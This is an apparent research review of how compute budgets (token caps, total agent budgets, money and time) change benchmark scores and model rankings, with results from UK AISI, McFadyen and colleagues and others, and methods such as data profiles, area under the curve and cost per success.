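Experiments that vary how long a model thinks, rather than where the evaluator stops it, give better evidence that long reasoning can hurt. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as their reasoning grew longer, but that accuracy fell on some new tasks designed to bring out failures. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on factual knowledge, and sometimes made results worse.

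In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to see which questions are sensitive to response length. On questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for responses about as long as its typical correct answer, and lower for much shorter or longer ones. This pattern was weak on easier and harder questions. For the 8B model, only 25 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions were in the 25% to 75% range, so the effect on its total score would be small.

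Length may also be a symptom of mistakes here, because a model that has gone wrong may keep writing. He and colleagues have some evidence that length is not only a symptom. After they trained the smallest model to write less, its accuracy improved on many of the questions it had sometimes got right, although training can change more than length.

### Reasoning models at caps up to 32,000 tokens

The models above are small, and most of their responses fit within 4,096 tokens. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested six larger reasoning models, which write much more, on 1,288 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. They set a cap of 256,000 tokens, high enough to have no practical effect, then calculated scores for smaller caps by marking every response longer than the cap as wrong. Because all the scores come from the same responses,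 they can't fall as the cap grows, and differences between them can't come from variation between runs.

| Model | Average tokens, uncapped | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 6.9% | 31.1% | 58.6% | 73.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,619 | 7.6% | 27.7% | 42.8% | 60.2% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| GLM-Air | 12,125 | 2.4% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 49.6% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
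| Hunyuan3 | 12,384 | 22.4% | 35.7% | 46.3% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 81.5% | 89.6% |
| Step-Flash | 13,907 | 25.8% | 40.9% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 0.1% | 7.8% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 55.9% | 80.0% | 92.2% |

Fewer than 5 points separate the six models without a cap, but 35 points separate Gemini-3-Flash from Qwen-3.6-Plus with an 8K cap. Qwen-3.6-Plus leads by about ten questions without a cap but comes last at every cap in the table.

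Models that wrote less generally lost less under a cap, but average length only roughly predicts the loss. Step-Flash has the second-highest average length and still scores highest at the 1K and 2K token caps. It wrote 4,502 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 31,432 on AIME, a much harder competition, so many of its shorter answers fit under a small cap.

Models might behave differently under a real cap, but another table in the same paper suggests that recalculating the scores works fairly well. That table includes two of the six models, and its token counts suggest a real cap of 2,048 tokens. Gemini-3-Flash scored 35.1% under that apparent cap, compared with 31.1% in the recalculated figures, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 28.3%, compared with 27.7%.

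A similar cap, rather than overthinking, probably explains an odd result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues report that it scored 80.0% on AIME at low effort and 43.3% at maximum effort. Its average response grew from 1,074 to 1,556 tokens between the two settings, and OpenAI's older o1 averaged 1,976 tokens on the same problems without solving any. A cap of about 2,048 tokens would have cut off many of the maximum-effort responses.

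### Whether brevity counts as capability

One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters worked out that the answer was 51 + 67 − 1 = 117 but kept checking, and it scored zero because it reached its cap of 8,192 tokens partway through writing "117" as its final answer. Another version of the model, which Zeng and colleagues had trained to write less, answered correctly in 1,897 tokens. Both versions could solve the problem, so whether the first deserves credit depends on whether stopping in time is part of the ability being measured.

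There is a good case for counting verbosity against a model. Users pay for tokens and wait for them. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also point out that long responses are impractical on phones and in real-time systems. Long responses are often avoidable, too. When Zeng and colleagues cut off a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 2,048 tokens, its score fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained for brevity scored 61.0% and 62.3% while using about 2,000 tokens on average, though they were allowed up to 8,192 on a hard problem. Those versions are better models for someone with a fixed budget.

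The same result supports the opposite view, because if training can remove two-thirds of a model's output and leave its accuracy almost unchanged, response length indicates little about which problems the model can solve. Models also write shorter answers when told their budget, as *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) notes. Guedes de Souza and Panisson did not tell their models the cap, and their mathematics prompt asked for "complete reasoning", so the small caps penalised models for following the prompt. Verma advises against treating a score as a measure of capability while the cap cuts off many responses, and recommends raising the cap until it cuts off almost none.

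Prices also support this view when the question is what a model can do. At the output prices that Zeng and colleagues list, Qwen-3.6-Plus would cost about 1 cent per problem with an 8,000-token cap and 3 cents without one. Removing the cap raises its score from 38.5% to 92.2%. Few people with a hard problem to solve would keep the cap to save about 2 cents, so the lower score reflects the cap more than the model's ability. It would still be the right score for a service that had to answer within 8,000 tokens.

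### What short caps leave open about agents

The largest cap in the four-model experiment, 4,096 tokens, is less than half a percent of the million tokens that Epoch AI allows for a FrontierMath problem. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also left out dedicated reasoning models such as o1, saying that a cap might not limit their hidden reasoning, although OpenAI's cap does cover it. Zeng and colleagues used newer models and far more tokens, but each attempt was still a single response.

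On single-answer questions, scores rise between 64 and 4,096 tokens mostly because more responses finish before the cap. An agent that has used a million tokens has usually run commands, read error messages and tried other approaches, so how much its score rises also depends on how well it learns from the results. A model that needs many tokens for a school mathematics problem could therefore be efficient over a long task, and a model that needs few could be inefficient. The reversal on GSM8K shows that a cap can change which model ranks first, but finding out whether and where the curves of frontier agents cross requires running those agents at the budgets they would actually use.

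## Experiments that vary the total budget given to agents

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports how larger budgets affected agents' performance in hacking exercises. UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular each tested agents on some of their own private tasks, with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newest models tested were released in November 2025. UK AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

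Both groups of models solved more with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Average success grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Later gains therefore take more tokens than earlier ones. If each doubling adds 4 points, an agent that scores 40% with 10 million tokens needs 20 million to reach 44%, 40 million to reach 48% and 80 million to reach 52%.

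A single long run is still fairly cheap. At UK AISI's limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, while runs on Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. The total cost grows because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each.

UK AISI acknowledges several limits to this evidence. The tasks all concern cybersecurity. The two organisations could not precisely separate the effects of the models from those of the scaffolds, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used large budgets. They also had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. The 8% figure is uncertain for the same reason, since an agent that first solved a task at 20 million tokens might have solved it at 8 million in another run.

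### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

In June, McFadyen and colleagues extended the experiment beyond cybersecurity. They ran six models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. They also reused UK AISI's results on two cyber tests. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with up to 100 million.

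On the five main benchmarks, an agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the software reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct one. In the other, the agent saw only the message "Your answer has been saved" and had to decide whether to continue. After three or more consecutive submissions, a separate language model checked whether they were all equivalent, and if so, the software ended the run. Each model ran five times per task in each condition.

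The table gives the average gain from the usual published budget (the upper end, where published budgets vary) to the budget in the study. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
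| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The wide spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam mean that the six models differed greatly in how much they gained.

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. Its scores rose faster per tenfold increase in budget than those on Humanity's Last Exam, though that rate is rough because it was measured over such a small budget range. McFadyen and colleagues say that scores on both software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond usual budgets, but this fits SWE-Bench Pro much better than TerminalBench.

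UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the difference between this result and the figures above comes from the starting budget. One million tokens is near the bottom of the range that evaluators have used on TerminalBench, whereas the June study measured gains from the top of that range.

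The July figure of 25% is probably also a relative gain, not a number of points. The same passage gives a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, which is too large to be in points, because in the June data FrontierMath gained only 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and Humanity's Last Exam gained 11.9 over a much wider range. FrontierMath's rise from about 51% to 62.5% is a relative gain of 23%, close to the reported 22%. If the 25% is relative too, the software benchmarks rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%.

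### How flat a plateau has to be

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget. With *S*(*b*) as the score at the maximum budget *b*, the slope in points per tenfold increase is

(*S*(*b*) − *S*(*b*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Remaining growth counted as weak if the score rose by less than 0.3 points in the second half of the budget.

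By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had stalled at a low level, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the attack.

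One or two runs can decide the outcome of this test. A FrontierMath curve for one model in one condition rests on 60 runs, so a single run that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and puts the model well above the line. On TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, two such runs are enough. The mixed results on SWE-Bench Pro, where the models above the line form no pattern by age or developer, could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why every model is above the line on TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks.

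The check for equivalent answers also helped to flatten some curves. Without feedback, it ended 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath and all of them on HealthBench before the tokens ran out. Those agents had stopped producing new answers, so a larger budget would have changed nothing under that rule, though a scaffold that pushed them towards a different approach might have made a difference. But on TerminalBench, over a third of the runs without feedback used up their ten million tokens.

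### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks that its predecessor never could, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens the model uses to solve them.

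They then estimated how each quantity changes with release date, adjusting for task difficulty. Their coefficients give the following differences between the oldest and newest models tested on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
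| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, but token savings were also large on some of them. The newest model needed about a quarter of the tokens the oldest one did on capture-the-flag tasks. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, it needed about 60% fewer.

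If a new model is only more efficient than an old one, its curve moves to the left, and the old model can catch up by spending more tokens. If the new model has greater reach, the old one stays behind at any budget in the tested range. The study can't separate efficiency from reach completely, because it measures reach within a fixed budget. Suppose an old model needs 60 million tokens for a task and a new one needs 40 million. With a limit of 50 million, the improvement counts as reach, although only efficiency has changed. Some of the increase on the capture-the-flag tasks may also come from efficiency, since all ten curves were still rising at the limit.

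Giving older and newer models the same low budget can hide the gap between them, because the tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be harder, and harder tasks generally take more tokens. On some benchmarks, newer models' curves also rose more steeply after passing 5%. The rank correlation between release date and slope, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve, was 0.94 on capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

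Suppose an old and a new model both score 30% with a million tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 points to the old model's score and 15 to the new one's. With 100 million tokens, they would score 40% and 60%. A matched comparison at one million tokens would correctly show a tie, but it would not show the 20-point gap at 100 million.

UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Two models with similar average curves may therefore succeed on different tasks.

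### Feedback and parallel attempts

Agents can spend the same number of tokens in different ways, so the total budget is only part of the protocol. The next table, from McFadyen and colleagues, first shows how many points agents gained by submitting again after their first answer. The last two columns compare one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of its tokens. With ten runs, a task counts as solved if any run succeeded.

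| Benchmark | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, with feedback | One long run (pass@1) | Ten short runs (pass@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |

Feedback clearly improved success on Humanity's Last Exam and had a smaller effect on SWE-Bench Pro. The effect on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant. An agent told that its answer is wrong can keep looking, and on Humanity's Last Exam the agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to make 90% of their gain. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the agents could not just try each option in turn.

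Whether these gains belong in a capability score depends on how the answers would be checked in practice. A programmer can run tests and a mathematician can check a formal proof, but someone with a hard question about history may be unable to tell which of twelve answers is right. This problem remains in the condition without feedback, because the scorer still gives credit if any submission is correct. McFadyen and colleagues report that, in a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

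HealthBench's large gains need particular caution. The benchmark has a continuous score, but for this table the study counts a run as successful if it scores above 0.38, the median, so a small improvement can move many runs above the threshold. The language model that grades the answers is also inconsistent. Compared with two stronger graders, it scored 17% of a sample of submissions more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average. They do in an average score, but pass@10 keeps the best of ten attempts, so errors in the model's favour count more than errors against it. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one large overestimate in ten submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the gain there is much more credible.

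Ten short runs do better than one long run only if each has enough tokens to make progress. They overtook the long run from about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only near the maximum budget on the other three benchmarks. They also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who divides the budget among ten attempts will therefore tend to find a smaller gap between old and new models than one who allows a single long attempt, even though both have matched the total number of tokens.

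The best way to divide a budget can also differ between models. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark for optimising the software that AI systems run on, compared one long run with two or four shorter ones at equal GPU-hours. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the long run on three tasks and with shorter runs on the other three. Choosing one long run or several short ones could therefore favour either model, even at the same total budget.

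### Time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

UK AISI also calculated how budgets affect 80% time horizons on its cyber tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For each budget, UK AISI counted a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within that budget, fitted a curve of success against human time, and found where the curve crossed 80%.

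At the current frontier, the estimated time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. A comparison of two equally capable models, one at each budget, could therefore show a sevenfold difference caused entirely by the budgets. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as UK AISI had estimated earlier, that difference would look like 13 months of progress.

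The budget also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. For models released over the past year, UK AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The 4.7-month doubling time for horizons covers models since late 2024, so dividing it by 1.6 to get 2.9 months would mix two periods. UK AISI doesn't give the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens for the past year alone. If it was 4 months, the doubling time at 50 million would be 2.5 months, and if it was 6 months, it would be 3.75. The 60% figure also probably rests on few models, because the fit uses only frontier models from a single year.

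### Human time and the tokens a task needs

UK AISI explains the longer horizons by the number of tokens that long tasks require. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had needed against the time a skilled person would take. It found a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

If α is 1, an agent uses twice as many tokens on a task that takes a person twice as long. If α is 0.7, it uses about 1.6 times as many.

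The examples UK AISI gives alongside this law don't fit it. In them, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so the law predicts 18 to 60 times as many tokens, not the thousand times as many in the examples. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so token use should be 230 to 2,400 times as high, but in the examples it is a million times as high. The examples imply an α of about 1.8. Even if the one-minute task took 10,000 tokens and the week-long work exactly a billion, α would be about 1.5.

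Results on The Last Ones fit the law more closely. The task would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week of work would take 60 million tokens. But UK AISI also cites MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs. A recent model used up to a billion tokens there on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

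The law and the examples may describe different things, because the law is based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the examples may reflect typical runs. The plot also leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget. These are likely to include the tasks that need the most tokens, and leaving them out would make α look smaller than it is. The July summary gives no equation that would show whether the law and the examples measure the same thing, and UK AISI describes the detailed analysis as forthcoming.

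Some outside evidence supports an α below 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared models with strong human solvers on mathematical programming puzzles. The number of tokens the models used per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time. But their probability of answering correctly fell exponentially as human solving time increased, so the paper concludes that the models are limited by reliability rather than by the tokens needed per correct answer.

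This may explain why UK AISI's horizons didn't grow even more. If agents failed long tasks only because they ran out of tokens, an α of 0.7 to 1.0 would mean that a budget 20 times as large made the horizon at least 20 times as long. The horizon became about seven times as long, so agents must also be failing many long tasks because of problems that more tokens don't fix.

### Where larger budgets helped less

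UK AISI noted in March that METR's results suggested performance might not keep improving at high token budgets on every software task. A later METR experiment found very low returns on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already highly optimised version. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5% respectively. METR estimates, with high uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% speedup, so $10,000 of human work would have bought about 4%.

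Agents sometimes don't use their whole budget. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that received thousands of dollars and six days to answer the research questions of unpublished papers. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, even though they could monitor their spending and had instructions to use the full amount. The papers' original authors rejected both results. A higher spending limit would not have helped these agents, which had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day.

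Better scaffolds might help where extra tokens alone do not. McFadyen and colleagues used one general scaffold and regard their results as a conservative estimate of what larger budgets can achieve. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) proposes a new way of organising an agent's search for solutions and compares it with existing methods on four long software tasks from the FrontierSWE benchmark. The new method trailed the best alternative on all four tasks with a quarter of the token budget, but led on all four with the full budget. Since a scaffold can change how quickly scores rise with budget, two models might rank differently under another scaffold even at the same budget.

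McFadyen and colleagues also read the scores for smaller budgets off the same long runs, although agents may work differently when they have a smaller budget. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested this with time limits on an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Apart from the stated limit and reminders of the time left, the prompts were almost identical. Performance at the same elapsed time varied significantly with the total time allowed, which suggests that the agent planned its work around the deadline. If UK AISI's agents knew their budgets, the small-budget parts of its curves may be wrong for agents that are given only a small budget.

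Agents that know their token budget can still plan poorly. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the instructions stated the budget of five million tokens, but some agents failed because they didn't track their token use well.

### Later sweeps and a crossing

More recent experiments mostly agree that larger budgets keep helping, with diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, with five sessions per problem. It rated their solutions with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players, and found that scores kept rising, but no faster than the logarithm of the tokens. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked agents for up to 72 hours and found that average performance followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time. The middle of such a curve looks like UK AISI's steady logarithmic growth and the end looks like a plateau,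 so the same agent can produce both patterns.

FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, varies money instead of tokens. As EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports, it gives agents 12 hours and a wallet of $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data in 21 machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4, 52.4 and 58.8 at the three levels. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 with $10 and 29.6 with $200. The gap between them therefore grew from about 20 points to 29. Opus 5.5 also scored higher with $10 than Kimi did with $200, so if larger wallets never lower scores, it was ahead at every budget in between. (A separate benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, which Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes, has the same name.)

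In these examples, larger budgets widen an existing lead, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) contains a case where the ranking changes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 each spent 12 hours improving a program that plays a dungeon game, and the table shows the best score each had reached by a given time.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
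|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

An evaluator who stopped after four hours would have ranked GPT-5.4 first. After six hours Opus 4.8 was ahead, and by the end it had scored over 70% more than GPT-5.4. These results come from a single task, and GPT-5.4's early lead of 1.4 to 1.6 points could be luck, but Opus 4.8's later lead is much larger.

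The crossing also can't be converted into a number of tokens, because the limit was on clock time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that tools took 54–73% of agents' run time, leaving less than half for generating text. Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to the time limit than the open-weight models in that study, although it took fewer steps per minute and spent more of its time running code. Two agents given six hours each may therefore have used very different numbers of tokens.

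## Methods for comparing models at matched compute

In a matched comparison, every model gets the same amount of one resource. Evaluators have matched tokens, money, arithmetic operations and time, and a model that leads when one of these is matched can trail when another is. Evaluators can also turn the results into a number in several ways, each of which can mislead.

### Tokens, money, operations or time

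Consider two invented models. For every token it generates, Large uses 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Small uses 20 billion. On some benchmark, Large needs a cap of 100,000 generated tokens per task to score 50%, and Small needs 400,000. Large costs $15 per million tokens and generates 50 tokens a second. Small costs $2 per million and generates 150 a second. Ignoring input tokens, this is what each model needs per task to score 50%:

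| Resource | Large | Small | Needs less | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 400,000 | Large | Which model gets there with less text? |
| Money | $1.50 | $0.80 | Small | Which model does more for a given sum? |
| Arithmetic operations | 40 quadrillion | 16 quadrillion | Small | Which model needs less computation? |
| Time | 33 minutes | 44 minutes | Large | Which model finishes sooner? |

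When both models get the same budget and it falls between the two figures in a row, the model with the lower figure scores at least 50% and the other scores below 50%. Large therefore scores higher when each model has 200,000 tokens, and Small scores higher when each has a dollar.

Token counts work well for comparing two methods on the same model, where each token costs about the same. They don't account for differences in size and price between models. Differences between tokenizers matter much less. Those that Nous Research measured would amount to about 0.6 points at the rate FrontierMath scores rose in UK AISI's study.

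Money is the best unit for asking what a company or an attacker could do with a given sum, and it can cover tools and rented computers as well as the model. But prices include the provider's profit margin and change over time, so a comparison in dollars should state the date and the prices used.

The operations in the table come from a common rule of two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter per token. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts only the active parameters. The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones, and attention costs more as the context grows. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for it:

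operations per token = 2*N* + 4 × layers × heads × head size × *L*

Here *N* is the number of active parameters and *L* is the number of tokens in the context. (Heads are parallel units within each layer's attention mechanism.)

This term can reverse the result for Large and Small. Suppose attention takes 2.6 million operations per token of context in Large and 1 million in Small, which are plausible figures for models of these sizes. If each model writes its tokens in one unbroken response, the average context is 50,000 tokens for Large and 200,000 for Small. Large then needs less compute in total, with 53 quadrillion operations against 96 quadrillion for Small. If compaction keeps the average context to 20,000 tokens for both models, Small needs less, with 24 quadrillion operations against 45 quadrillion for Large.

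Outsiders can make this calculation only for models whose size and design are public. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) reports it for 19 open models, with attention included. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters reasoned at such length that they matched the accuracy of models with over 30 billion, often using fewer operations. A comparison by tokens would have favoured the larger models.

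The number of operations also predicts cost and speed imperfectly, because a server has to read parameters from memory as well as calculate with them. If a model uses one expert in eight for each token, a server that handles one request at a time reads an eighth of the experts per step. A server that handles 32 requests together reads about 99% of the experts per step, according to the formula in *Inference economics of language models*, but shares that reading among all 32 requests. The number of operations per token is the same in both cases.

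### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Hansen and colleagues describe two ways to compare optimisers on a graph of performance against budget. One can draw a vertical line to compare their performance at a fixed budget, or a horizontal line to compare the budgets they need to reach a fixed level of performance. For language models, the vertical line gives *S*(*b*), the score at budget *b*, and the horizontal line gives the smallest budget at which *S*(*b*) reaches a chosen score *s*.

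An evaluator can compare two models at a fixed budget by giving both the same token limit, counting tokens the same way and subtracting one score from the other. The result applies only to that budget, and the ranking may reverse at another. If the budget is so large that both models solve nearly every task, the scores also won't show any difference in how many tokens each one needs.

Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets because the result is a ratio, such as "seven times faster". They argue that, for an optimiser, reaching a value half as large has no general meaning because nobody knows in advance how much harder that is. This objection is weaker for language models because the share of tasks solved is easy to understand.

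Fixed targets have problems of their own. A model that never reaches the target gets no number, only a lower bound on the budget it needs. The ratio can also be very imprecise where the curve is nearly flat. If the score is uncertain by *e* points and rises by *g* points per tenfold increase in tokens, the budget is uncertain by a factor of about

10^(*e*/*g*)

On FrontierMath, where scores rise 11.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a 5-point error in the score changes the estimated token ratio between two models by a factor of 2.7. On SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rise only about 1 point per tenfold increase, the same error changes it by a factor of about 100,000, which is far too much to support a claim that one model needs a tenth of the tokens.

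Setting the target relative to each model's own best score solves the first problem but favours weak models. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a measure among its baselines. It divides the budget needed to reach 90% of peak accuracy by the peak accuracy. Suppose one model peaks at 20% and needs 10,000 tokens to reach 18%, while another peaks at 80% and needs a million tokens to reach 72%. Comparing budgets alone, the weak model looks 100 times more token-efficient, although it solves few of the tasks. Dividing each budget by the model's peak accuracy reduces that ratio to 25.

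### The whole curve and its area

Publishing the whole curve avoids choosing one budget or target. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, proposed this for optimisers and called the curve a "data profile". It gives the share of problems solved within each budget, which is the same quantity as *S*(*b*), and an unsolved problem counts as needing an infinite budget. Earlier studies had mostly compared optimisers at one large limit, which is little help to someone who can't run that many evaluations.

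Data profiles divide the budget by one more than the number of variables in the problem, because problems with more variables usually need more function evaluations. An evaluator of agents could similarly divide tokens by the time a skilled person needs for the task, so that long tasks don't all bunch together at the right of the graph.

An older kind of graph, the performance profile, divides the number of evaluations each solver needs on a problem by the fewest any solver needs. It can show, for example, that one solver needs more than twice as many evaluations as the best solver on a fifth of the problems. But adding a new solver can change the other solvers' ratios, whereas a solver's data profile doesn't depend on which others are compared. This difference matters for leaderboards, which add models every month.

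Readers often want one number anyway, and the area under the curve provides one. Wu and colleagues add up trapezoids between neighbouring budgets on a logarithmic scale and divide by the width of the range:

area = Σ ½[*S*(*b*ᵢ) + *S*(*b*ᵢ₊₁)] × [log *b*ᵢ₊₁ − log *b*ᵢ] / [log *b*max − log *b*min]

Averaging scores over a logarithmic scale of token budgets gives each doubling of the budget equal weight. On a linear scale with budgets up to 100 million tokens, the range from 50 million to 100 million would count for half of the average.

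Two models can have the same area even when their score curves cross. For example, one model might score 50%, 52% and 54% at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, while another scores 30%, 52% and 74%. Both have an area of 52%, although the first leads by 20 points at the smallest budget and the second leads by 20 points at the largest. If the range starts at 10 million tokens instead, the areas are 53% and 63%, so the choice of range can determine which model ranks higher.

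Some single-number scores that combine accuracy and compute also depend on arbitrary units. Prucs and colleagues divide average accuracy by the base-10 logarithm of the average number of operations. A model that scores 60% with 10¹⁵ operations gets 4.0, and one that scores 66% with ten times as many gets 4.1, so the second looks more efficient. Counting in trillions of operations changes the results to 20 and 16.5, which reverses the order, so a ratio with a logarithm in the denominator should not decide a ranking.

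### Cost per success

Cost per success is the total spending on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. According to UK AISI, Irregular proposed it as a measure of whether cyber tasks are economically feasible. If 100 runs cost an average of $10 each and 40 succeed, the cost per success is $25.

Hansen and colleagues use the same calculation for optimisers, with function evaluations instead of money. It estimates the expected cost of restarting until an attempt succeeds:

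expected cost = average cost of a success + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × average cost of a failure

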